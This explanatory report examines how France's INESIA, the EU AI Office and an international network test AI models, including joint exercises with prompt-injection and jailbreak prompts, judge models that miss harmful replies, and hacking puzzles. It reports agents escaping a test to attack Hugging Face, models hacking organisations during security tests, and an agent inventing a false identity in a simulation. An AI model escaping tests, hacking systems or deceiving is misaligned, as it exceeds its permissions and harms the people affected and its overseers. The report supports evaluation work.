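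The remaining regulatory project, SEPIA, covers the cybersecurity of AI products and of security products that use AI. ANSSI has led it since 2025, with Inria, LNE, the defence ministry's AI agency and the laboratories that test security products for certification. They are first cataloguing known attacks and possible defences. They will then develop evaluations and penetration tests (attempts to break into a system) for outside auditors to carry out. ANSSI would write the method and private firms would do most of the testing, so a small public team could get much more testing done than it could do itself. However, a fault in the method would recur in every audit. ANSSI seems aware of this risk, since in August 2026 it invited bids from contractors to give the SEPIA group a second opinion on its approach, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode*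 (2026).

Three projects cover the risks of the most capable models, the risks of AI agents, and France's part in the Network. The members plan to identify the most relevant research, assess ways of reducing each risk and assemble test data. They want to provide a counterweight to developers' own risk analyses. LeMagIT reports that outsiders generally have to rely on developers for information about hacking and nuclear, biological and chemical threats. UK AISI's work is an important exception, but the description largely fits France's position.

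The rest of the programme includes open competitions on particular evaluation tasks, annual scientific meetings, and shared software and hardware for testing. The shared infrastructure may matter most, because members using the same system can repeat each other's tests. LeMagIT found no public dates for the most important deliverables.

### Published work and relations with Mistral

INESIA's members have published more guidance than test results. In February 2025 ANSSI presented an analysis of the cyber risks to AI systems, which 19 international partners signed along with the three other members of INESIA. ANSSI then based a crisis exercise on it, in which specialists in AI and cybersecurity practised responding to an attack on an AI system. The exercise report (ANSSI, 2025) covers good practice and sharing information during an incident, and neither it nor the earlier analysis measures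 what a particular model can do.

Inria also announced a public ranking of language models in French, prepared with LNE, the national computing agency GENCI and the company Hugging Face. One of its tests uses questions from the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving exam. The results help French buyers compare products, but a model may have been trained on old exam papers and their answers, and a good exam result is not evidence of safety. In the Network's joint exercise on agents, France contributed variations on the tests.

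None of this is a published INESIA evaluation of a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. INESIA also does not appear to have a public testing agreement with any foreign developer, or with Mistral AI, the Paris company that builds France's best-known language models.

Mistral is an obvious subject for INESIA. The French state is giving all its employees a chatbot built on technology from Mistral and the cloud company Outscale, and aims to finish by the end of 2026, according to Alliancy's *Avec « Notre IA », l’État accélère sa mue souveraine dans l’intelligence artificielle*. AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports that Mistral came last of nine companies in a 2026 ranking of risk management by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Mistral replied that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards.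 But three Chinese companies that also release such models ranked higher, and Mistral had not answered the questionnaire. The ranking uses public data and information from companies to assess how they manage risk, so it gives only indirect evidence about their models.

INESIA could supply the missing evidence without waiting for an agreement, because Mistral lets anyone download many of its models. Evaluators elsewhere have already tested some of them, and Mistral Large 3 resisted hardly any of the South Korean or American attacks in XL-SafetyBench. A similar test in French that treated uncertainty as carefully as LNE does would help every ministry that uses the chatbot.

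France needs developers' cooperation to evaluate closed models. In Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*, Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, says that evaluation will remain utopian if developers refuse to share information such as model weights. He proposes building test benches that only France has, so that developers want its evaluations. UK AISI probably earned its access in much the same way. The Paris call of November 2026 may make companies more willing to cooperate, but France still has to build the test benches.

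### What pooling gains and costs

Pooling let France join the Network's work immediately, using staff who already knew how to test software. A new institute would have had to find premises, agree pay scales and compete for scarce specialists, as Japan's institute has found. ANSSI's place under the SGDSN may also help with sensitive findings, because its staff already handle secret information. The grants that fund much of Canada's research don't provide this advantage.

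The arrangement is much less suited to testing an unreleased model. INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot hire an evaluator, buy computers or sign a confidentiality agreement in its own name, and a member or a ministry has to do so instead. A developer would want to know which agency would hold its model, who else could see the results and who could order the work to stop. Japan's institute has more members and the same problem, but it has a central office, and INESIA has announced no comparable team.

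It is also unclear who decides when the supervisors disagree. Suppose ANSSI finds a serious weakness in a Mistral model shortly before a large export contract. The SGDSN might want to warn users, while the DGE would prefer to give the company more time. Canada faces a similar conflict over Cohere. Setting publication rules before testing starts would help in both countries.

Each member also has other work, and its own managers set its priorities. La Lettre reports heavy demand for ANSSI's advice on products that contain AI. A Sénat report on the 2025 budget described lower funding and flat staffing at the SGDSN, and discussed how ANSSI could cope with its new duties. The SGDSN's budget rose by €23 million in 2026, which should ease the pressure, but a major cyberattack would still take ANSSI's best people away from AI evaluation. Inria's researchers, like Canada's grant holders, have little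 to gain from routine testing.

Pooling therefore seems to work well for writing methods and supporting regulators, but not for testing each new frontier model within days of receiving it. France could fix much of this weakness without a new law if one member employed a permanent team of perhaps 15 or 20 evaluators and signed agreements with developers on behalf of all four.

### The division of work with the EU AI Office

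Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. National authorities supervise most AI systems built for particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and INESIA is meant to provide the French authorities with methods for this work. Le Voyer describes its scope as the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. These requirements apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, many of which are far less advanced than frontier models. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so INESIA has more time to prepare its tools.

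The division is less clear for the most capable models. INESIA's projects on their risks overlap with the AI Office's work, but INESIA has no legal power to demand information from a developer. Its most useful role in this area would be to supply tests and specialists when the Office obtains access. France and Germany moved in that direction on 17 July 2026, when they agreed in Bonn that their evaluation bodies would cooperate and help strengthen the Office's expertise. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) reports that their declaration did not specify any projects or funding. The article also calls INESIA a "future" institute, probably by mistake, as it had launched almost 18 months earlier.

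## The EU AI Office and testing backed by law

The EU AI Office is the only one of the six bodies whose tests are backed by law. Its evaluators work in the same office as the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act. A developer that sells a model in Europe and refuses to let the Office test it risks a large fine.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the Office's formal decisions. The Office oversees general-purpose models, AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

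### From a request for information to a fine

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. These duties began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish a breach until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

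An investigation usually starts with a request for information. *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission ask for the documents that the Act requires and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Before sending a request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which gives both sides a chance to settle the matter informally.

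If a company's answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation, regardless of the company's answers, to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Office's scientific panel of outside experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can then use its own staff or appointed experts. The Commission may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal.

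An evaluator could learn little from source code alone, because most of what a language model can do depends on its weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore also lists access to the weights, the machines that host the model, and the model's internal state while it runs, which evaluators may also modify. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' work, because the developer could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

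On paper, this is more than UK AISI gets by agreement. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

If the Office finds a problem, the company can offer a commitment to fix it. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. It can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A full investigation could take many months, so the implementing regulation allows interim measures in urgent cases. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests a breach.

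The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation, so refusing access is risky even if the model is safe. South Korea's maximum fine, by comparison, is about $20,000.

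Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years to act, and each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

| Power | Article | Known use by 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | yes, since August |
| Evaluate a model and demand access to it | 92 | none announced |
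| Require corrective measures or restrict a model | 93 | none announced |
| Fine the provider | 101 | none announced |

### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

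Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the companies. Some providers did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

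It is less clear how much pressure a first request puts on a company. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes such requests to model providers as legally binding and says that a company can be fined for ignoring one. According to Euractiv, however, the Commission would first send another request and impose a fine only if that also went unanswered. Because these accounts differ, a company with a large European business would be unwise to ignore a first request.

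The requests followed two serious incidents. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both. According to a summary of that report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent formal requests because it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. These subjects are so close to the August questions that she may have been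 talking about the same letters.

In November, the Commission followed up by asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

None of this required anyone in Brussels to test a model. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which several non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to use its stronger powers as well. The signatories note that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. This criticism is fair, because if a company writes that its model failed a hacking test, the Office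 cannot tell from that statement whether the company gave the model suitable tools and enough attempts.

### Staff, pay and outside experts

Press reports give several similar staff figures that count different groups. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure for the evaluation unit. A Commission official gave Soares figures for the Office and for two of its six teams.

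| People | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | the whole Office, 30 July 2026 | Soares |
| 38 | the AI safety team, 30 July 2026 | Soares |
| 34 | the regulation and compliance team, 30 July 2026 | Soares |
| 36 | the evaluation unit, 28 July 2026 | Stan |
| 38 | additional posts, proposed for the whole Office | Soares |

The best comparison for UK AISI's technical staff of over 100 is the safety team of 38, though some of the 38 may not run tests. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) presents the 38 additional posts as an expansion already under way. According to Soares, they were only a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, still fewer than UK AISI's technical staff.

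Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimates that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models and that the job probably needs more than 150. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, gave Soares the same figure for enforcement staff and wants them to concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Dagens PS against spending all the Office's resources on hacking and loss of control because those risks make headlines. With so few people, the Office can't fully follow both pieces of advice.

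The Office struggles to recruit. In autumn 2025 it had unfilled leadership posts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. EU pay scales are rigid, and hiring takes so many months that candidates accept other jobs. UK AISI can pay above normal government rates. More money alone would not solve the Office's problem, because the Commission would also need to hire specialists faster and pay them outside the usual scales.

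Outside experts fill some of the gap. The scientific panel has 60 independent members, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Office's lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Its members can give advice, prompt the Commission to request information, and alert the Office to a systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint them directly as evaluators, which would be the quickest way to assemble a team for an urgent case.

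For other evaluators, the Commission can publish a call for applicants and keep a standing list, or use its ordinary purchasing procedure. The implementing regulation sets out the selection rules but not the number of contractors or their pay. It also requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, or has had a contract with one in the past 12 months. This is sensible, but it could rule out some of the best candidates, because few firms have experience of testing frontier models and many of them got it by working for developers. The rule does not exclude these firms automatically, so the Commission will have to weigh each firm's experience against its ties to developers.

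Experts also need strong security to handle an unreleased model or its weights. They have to keep developers' secrets, and the Commission checks their security arrangements before appointing them. A developer can object to an expert and give reasons but has no veto.

These rules give the Office design authority over its evaluations, and its power to demand access gives it part of infrastructure authority. It still has to find the computing power and staff for a demanding test. The Office has some experience as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the Network's 2025 exercise on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

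Other institutes may not learn much from an evaluation under Article 92, because the Commission must protect business secrets in the documents it obtains for enforcement proceedings. It could publish its method and a summary of the results, but a developer facing a fine will probably argue that many of the details are secret.

### What the Code of Practice promises

Most large developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that explains how to comply with the Act. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

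Signatories to the safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and for a developer that searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, to look for risks the first tests missed.

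The developer chooses who tests the model before release and does not have to choose the Office. If a private firm did the work, the Office would see what the developer reported about it. A firm that wants another contract may be reluctant to deliver bad news. The exceptions also require judgement, since a developer that finds a new model "similarly safe" relies partly on its own earlier tests. The August question about access for outside evaluators suggests the Commission wants to know how companies are keeping this promise.

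Under Commitment 8 of the Code, signatories also decide who oversees risk, who is responsible for it, who monitors it and who checks that the controls work, and they give these people enough staff, money and computing power. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) turns this commitment into a detailed checklist. Clear responsibilities would help investigators find the right person to question after an incident, but they do not give outsiders any right to test.

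### A model that is not sold in Europe

Suppose a Californian developer trains a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. The developer lets 20 American companies use the model but offers it to nobody in the EU, where the developer still sells an older one. The Office asks to test the new model, and the developer declines.

The developer would probably be within its rights, because Articles 91 and 92 apply to the "provider" of the model concerned. artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 91* defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. The developer of a model that is unavailable in the EU generally does not meet this definition, so the Office can ask for access but cannot compel it. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, gave the same explanation when the EU had no access to Anthropic's Mythos in April.

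The older model gives the Office some influence. The Office can demand documents about that model, test it if the legal grounds exist, and fine the developer for refusing. Some of the documents would describe practices that also apply to the new model, such as how the company guards its weights. But the Office would not be able to run any hacking tasks on the new model.

The answer could change if the developer used the new model internally. The Decoder notes that, under EU guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. If the new model checked every request that European customers sent to the older one, and the service could not run without it, the Office would have a good argument that the Act covers both models. The same might be true if the developer used the new model to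 rank job applicants in Lyon.

The Office would first have to find out about this internal use. A document about the older model might mention it, or an employee might report it through the EU's new whistleblower tool. The developer could then go to court, since the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the Act and EU judges have the final say.

If the developer later launched the new model in Europe, the Office could use its full powers from that day. The Commission might even be able to stop the launch with interim measures, but it would need initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Refusing to share a model outside the Act's reach would hardly count as a breach.

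The hacking incidents of 2026 raise the same question in a less clear-cut case. The agents escaped during the companies' own tests, so no European customer was using them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship at the time. This may help the Commission, because companies normally sell their flagships. If the companies accept the Commission's questions without a legal challenge, the dispute may stay unresolved until the Office asks for something they are less willing to give.

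### Can the European market secure access?

The main argument for the Office is that developers want to sell in the EU, so they will accept testing as a condition of doing so. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company and cut off its access to the market. The law also covers companies that would never volunteer. Meta refused to sign the Code, and a Chinese developer may not want to work with a Western government. Both must still answer the Commission if they provide their models in the EU, whereas UK AISI cannot make either of them cooperate.

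The prospect of enforcement may also encourage companies to cooperate early. In May 2026, three months before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had not yet decided whether the Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA or another department would receive it. This single offer is weak evidence that the law encouraged cooperation. OpenAI may have wanted good relations with its future regulator, but it may equally have wanted to look more open than Anthropic, whose talks with the Commission were going more slowly.

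However, a developer can release a model elsewhere first. If it earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, and holding back its newest model costs it a quarter of those sales, a year's delay would cost it 5% of its worldwide revenue, which is more than the maximum fine. A two-month delay would cost only about 0.8%. Many companies might accept that loss to fix problems before the Office can inspect the model, especially if American customers already have it. On these assumptions, the European market is valuable enough to discourage a long delay but not a short one.

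A delay matters because governments most need information in the first weeks after a new capability appears. UK AISI has tested several models before release, but the Office's legal right to access generally begins when a model enters the European market. By then, criminals elsewhere may have been using it for months. The law helps even less when a developer considers a model too dangerous to sell to the public. The developer can lawfully keep that model from the Office, although it is the kind a government would most want to test.

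A threat to remove a model from the market is also less convincing once people depend on it. European companies and public bodies rely heavily on American software, so a sudden ban would disrupt their work as well as the developer's. Restricting a new model would be easier, because few customers would have built anything on it yet.

American pressure makes these powers politically riskier to use. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission could reduce this risk by starting with a narrow request for access to one model and publishing its reasons,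 though this might not help if the White House wants a dispute.

Market power therefore gives the Office a strong claim to test models that are on sale in Europe, but little claim to see them before launch. Like the other five bodies, it depends on goodwill for early access. Companies have some reason to cooperate, because sharing a model before launch could let them settle the Office's questions privately and avoid a formal investigation later. The Office would need evaluators who can find faults within days and a secure place to keep the model. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect any model it received, its spokesman said only that it would take the necessary precautions.

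## The joint testing exercises, who designed and ran them, and what they found

The six bodies can't count on seeing a model before its launch, but they can all practise on models that anyone may download. The Network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, mostly on such models. The published reports describe the methods, the results and who did what, so they are good evidence of how the six bodies test together.

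### The pilot of November 2024

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes wanted to know whether three teams testing the same model would get the same result. They chose Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 asks questions about short texts, including some whose answers are not in the text, to see how readily a model makes up answers. MMMLU compares a model's performance in fourteen languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams met every week and used two programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

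At first, the GSM8K scores were more than 5 percentage points apart, although all three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on reply length, and their programs extracted the final answer differently. If the limit cuts a reply off before its last line, or the reply ends in "42 apples" when the program accepts only "42", the program marks a correct solution as wrong. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

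| Institute | GSM8K, corrected | SQuAD2.0 | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% | 77.5 | four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | no examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | no examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The SQuAD2.0 scores are F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it gives. For this test, the teams deliberately prompted the model differently. The American team spent more time improving its prompts and scored over 9 points higher than the British team. Both scores are valid, but the American one is closer to the model's best performance.

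Singapore's 6.3-point correction was about ten times the 0.6-point uncertainty that the British team reported for its own GSM8K score. That kind of uncertainty covers chance variation but not software faults, so a reader who saw only one institute's result would have had no hint that anything was wrong. Metrologists compare results from different laboratories for the same reason.

The pilot revealed little about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning good models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. None of the three benchmarks measured a dangerous ability. Of the six bodies, only Singapore's has a documented role, which is unsurprising because several of the others had barely opened or did not yet exist.

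The American team ran MMMLU alone and found that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the team had given the model worked examples in English for every language. After discussing the results, members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and the next exercise relied heavily on these speakers.

### Ten languages in February 2025

The second exercise examined whether safeguards work outside English and whether a judge model can grade replies in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

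The full set had 699 prompts. Of these, 400 came from an MLCommons benchmark and covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Another 48, about private and sensitive information, came from Japan's AnswerCarefully dataset. The remaining 251 were attempts to trick a model into breaking its instructions, for example by revealing a password. Vij and colleagues count over 6,000 newly translated prompts, roughly equal to nine full translations of the set (9 × 699 = 6,291). However, Canada's tests used only 148 prompts in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi, so the exercise used at most about 5,300 translated prompts.

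The two models tested were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both open-weight. The report lists both at 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is right for Gemma, but the open-weight versions of Mistral Large available at the time had 123 billion. The report labels the scores Model A and Model B, so a company choosing between the two models cannot tell which did better.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the guide for grading the replies. Japan, which co-led the language tests, also ran its own tests in Japanese, and Australia ran its own in Mandarin. The other members translated prompts or corrected machine translations, graded replies in their languages and analysed the results.

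The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of replies that human graders considered safe and relevant. It averaged 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B, and every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. Both models were weakest against the prompts designed to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of these prompts.

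### How large a difference has to be

Three of the five harm categories had 100 prompts each. If a model gives acceptable answers to 80 of 100, and the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 points. If an evaluator then tests a second language on a different 100 prompts, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. The difference would have to reach about 11 points (1.96 × 5.7) to be unlikely to be due to chance, and many differences between languages would be smaller than that.

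The exercise could detect smaller differences than this because it used the same prompts in each language. A prompt that is hard in English is usually hard in French too, so its difficulty cancels out, and only prompts that get different verdicts in the two languages affect the comparison. If 12 of 100 prompts do, a difference of about 7 points (1.96 × √12) is statistically significant at the 5% level.

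Relying on a single run per language reduces that advantage. A model's replies vary from run to run, so some of those 12 verdicts might also have differed between two runs in the same language, and nobody can tell which ones differed because of the language. Singapore compared three runs in English and two in Japanese and found them consistent enough, but most of the other languages had no such check.

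South Korea's results for the trick prompts are still convincing. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29. If the language made no difference, both numbers would be around 64, give or take 11.

On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B. This result is surprising, but the evidence for it is weaker. The highest score among nine languages is likely to be partly luck, so some of the difference may be chance.

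### What the judge model missed

The discrepancy rate is the share of replies on which the judge model and the human graders disagree. It was over 5% in six of the ten languages and highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). In a typical disagreement, the reply began with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge model accepted it because of the warning.

A judge can have a low discrepancy rate and still miss most harmful replies. Japan's institute published the full comparison for 400 replies from each model to the MLCommons prompts. For one model, the human graders found 30 replies unacceptable, and the judge caught only 11 of them. It missed nearly two thirds of the harmful replies, yet it disagreed with the humans about acceptability on only 19 of 400 replies, or under 5%. In this comparison it never flagged a reply that the humans had accepted, so an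 evaluator would have needed to recheck only the replies it approved. The Japanese graders also noted that they could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have inflated the agreement.

The analyses by native speakers include details that don't show in the averages. When asked in Farsi for defence secrets, one model refused to reveal any, but then recommended sending such information through messaging apps popular among Farsi speakers, such as Telegram. The judge accepted the reply. One Canadian evaluator graded all the Farsi replies, and nobody else checked the grades.

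Canada's Cantonese evaluator found that the models rarely answered fully in Cantonese, often using Mandarin or English instead. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was harmless in Canada, where the copyright has expired. France found that scores in French and English differed by only about 1 point on average. But in French, both models did 8 to 10 points worse on the trick prompts and 6 to 8 points better on questions about private information.

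UK AISI led a separate cybersecurity strand at the same time. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently*, record that the UK ran the tests and France contributed its own benchmark. Japan and South Korea translated benchmarks, while Australia, the United States and the EU AI Office contributed to the analysis.

### Agents, fraud and leaks in July 2025

The third exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents and was the largest the Network had run. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led one on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both strands.

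In Singapore's strand, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller and open-weight. The agents used simulated tools, such as email and file search, so their mistakes could not hurt anyone. The criteria for passing depended on the situation.

| Situation | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | the agent refuses | it carries out all or part of the request |
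| The task is harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction | it ignores or rejects the instruction | it follows any of the instruction, or refuses the harmless task |
| The task is harmless but vague or risky | it finishes safely or asks for clarification | it refuses, does something harmful or cannot finish |

The pass rate is the share of all tasks that human graders mark as passes. The discrepancy rate is the share of graded tasks on which the judge model disagrees with the humans. It leaves out tasks the humans could not grade, for instance because a tool broke down. Suppose the humans mark 62 of the 156 tasks as passes and 84 as failures, and cannot grade the other 10. The pass rate is 62 ÷ 156, or about 40%. If the judge model disagrees with them on 36 of the 146 graded tasks, the discrepancy rate is 36 ÷ 146, or about 25%.

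Model A passed an average of 46% of the tasks, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, with a range of about 14% to 35%. These rates are far below those in the language exercise, though the models and tasks were different. They also reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent loses points when it cannot carry out a harmless task. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for this reason.

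An agent can also look safe because it lacks skill, as some of the national models did in XL-SafetyBench. Canada found that Model B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The researchers looked more closely and concluded that the model was worse at using its tools in Farsi, so it often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

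Two other models served as judges. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case a judge classified the result as an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent had started on a harmful task.

Some agents noticed that the situation was artificial. One invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising the user to handle "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The graders counted at least seven such cases in English. More realistic tools would make this less likely.

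Several members added work of their own beyond translating and grading. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. France tested a different model and rewrote the judges' instructions, which had asked the judge to work out which of the three situations applied even though the evaluators already knew. South Korea tested the models at eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random their answers are, with five runs at each, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models usually passed more often, but one did not on the fraud tasks, and its researchers could not explain why.

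### Hacking tests under changing conditions

UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute ran the cybersecurity tests. They gave two open-weight models, labelled E and F, puzzles in which an agent has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. The puzzles came from Cybench, which has 40 at a professional level, and Intercode, which has 79 that proved much easier. The agents tried each puzzle ten times under standard conditions, and the institutes then changed one condition at a time. The United States took no part in the third exercise, but the three institutes used US CAISI's version of Cybench.

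With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark affected scores much more than any of the test conditions did. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt made little difference, partly because agents that lost one programming tool often did the same work with another. Raising the temperature lowered Model E's score but not Model F's, although the report's closing summary swaps the two models.

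Model E used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. Doubling the allowance hardly helped, because the transcripts show that in over half of its attempts, Model E at some point repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F was more likely to give up.

The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. One puzzle's instructions gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A better agent might have worked around many of these faults, but the scores probably understate what both models could do. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with this analysis, which needs patience and programming knowledge but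 no access to the models.

### Who held authority over the tests

Adan and colleagues compared the members' roles to find out whether taking part in an evaluation also brings control over it. They looked at the three joint exercises and at twelve African evaluation projects. Their paper is the source of the distinction between design authority and infrastructure authority. Within design authority, they separate setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from contributing tasks or languages under someone else's rules. Combining the two kinds of authority gives four configurations:

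- Extractive collaboration: the evaluator contributes data, labour or some tasks, while others control the design and the resources.
- Dependent innovation: the evaluator designs the test but needs other people's resources to run or continue it.
- Execution without design: the evaluator runs tests that others designed.
- Constrained independence: the evaluator designs and runs the test but lacks the money or staff to expand or sustain it.

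For the joint exercises, they coded 29 roles, one for each member in each exercise apart from the United States in the third.

| Member | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | led and ran tests | led and ran tests | led and ran tests |
| Japan | not recorded | co-led, ran its own tests | translated, graded, analysed |
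| South Korea | not recorded | translated, graded, analysed | ran its own variations |
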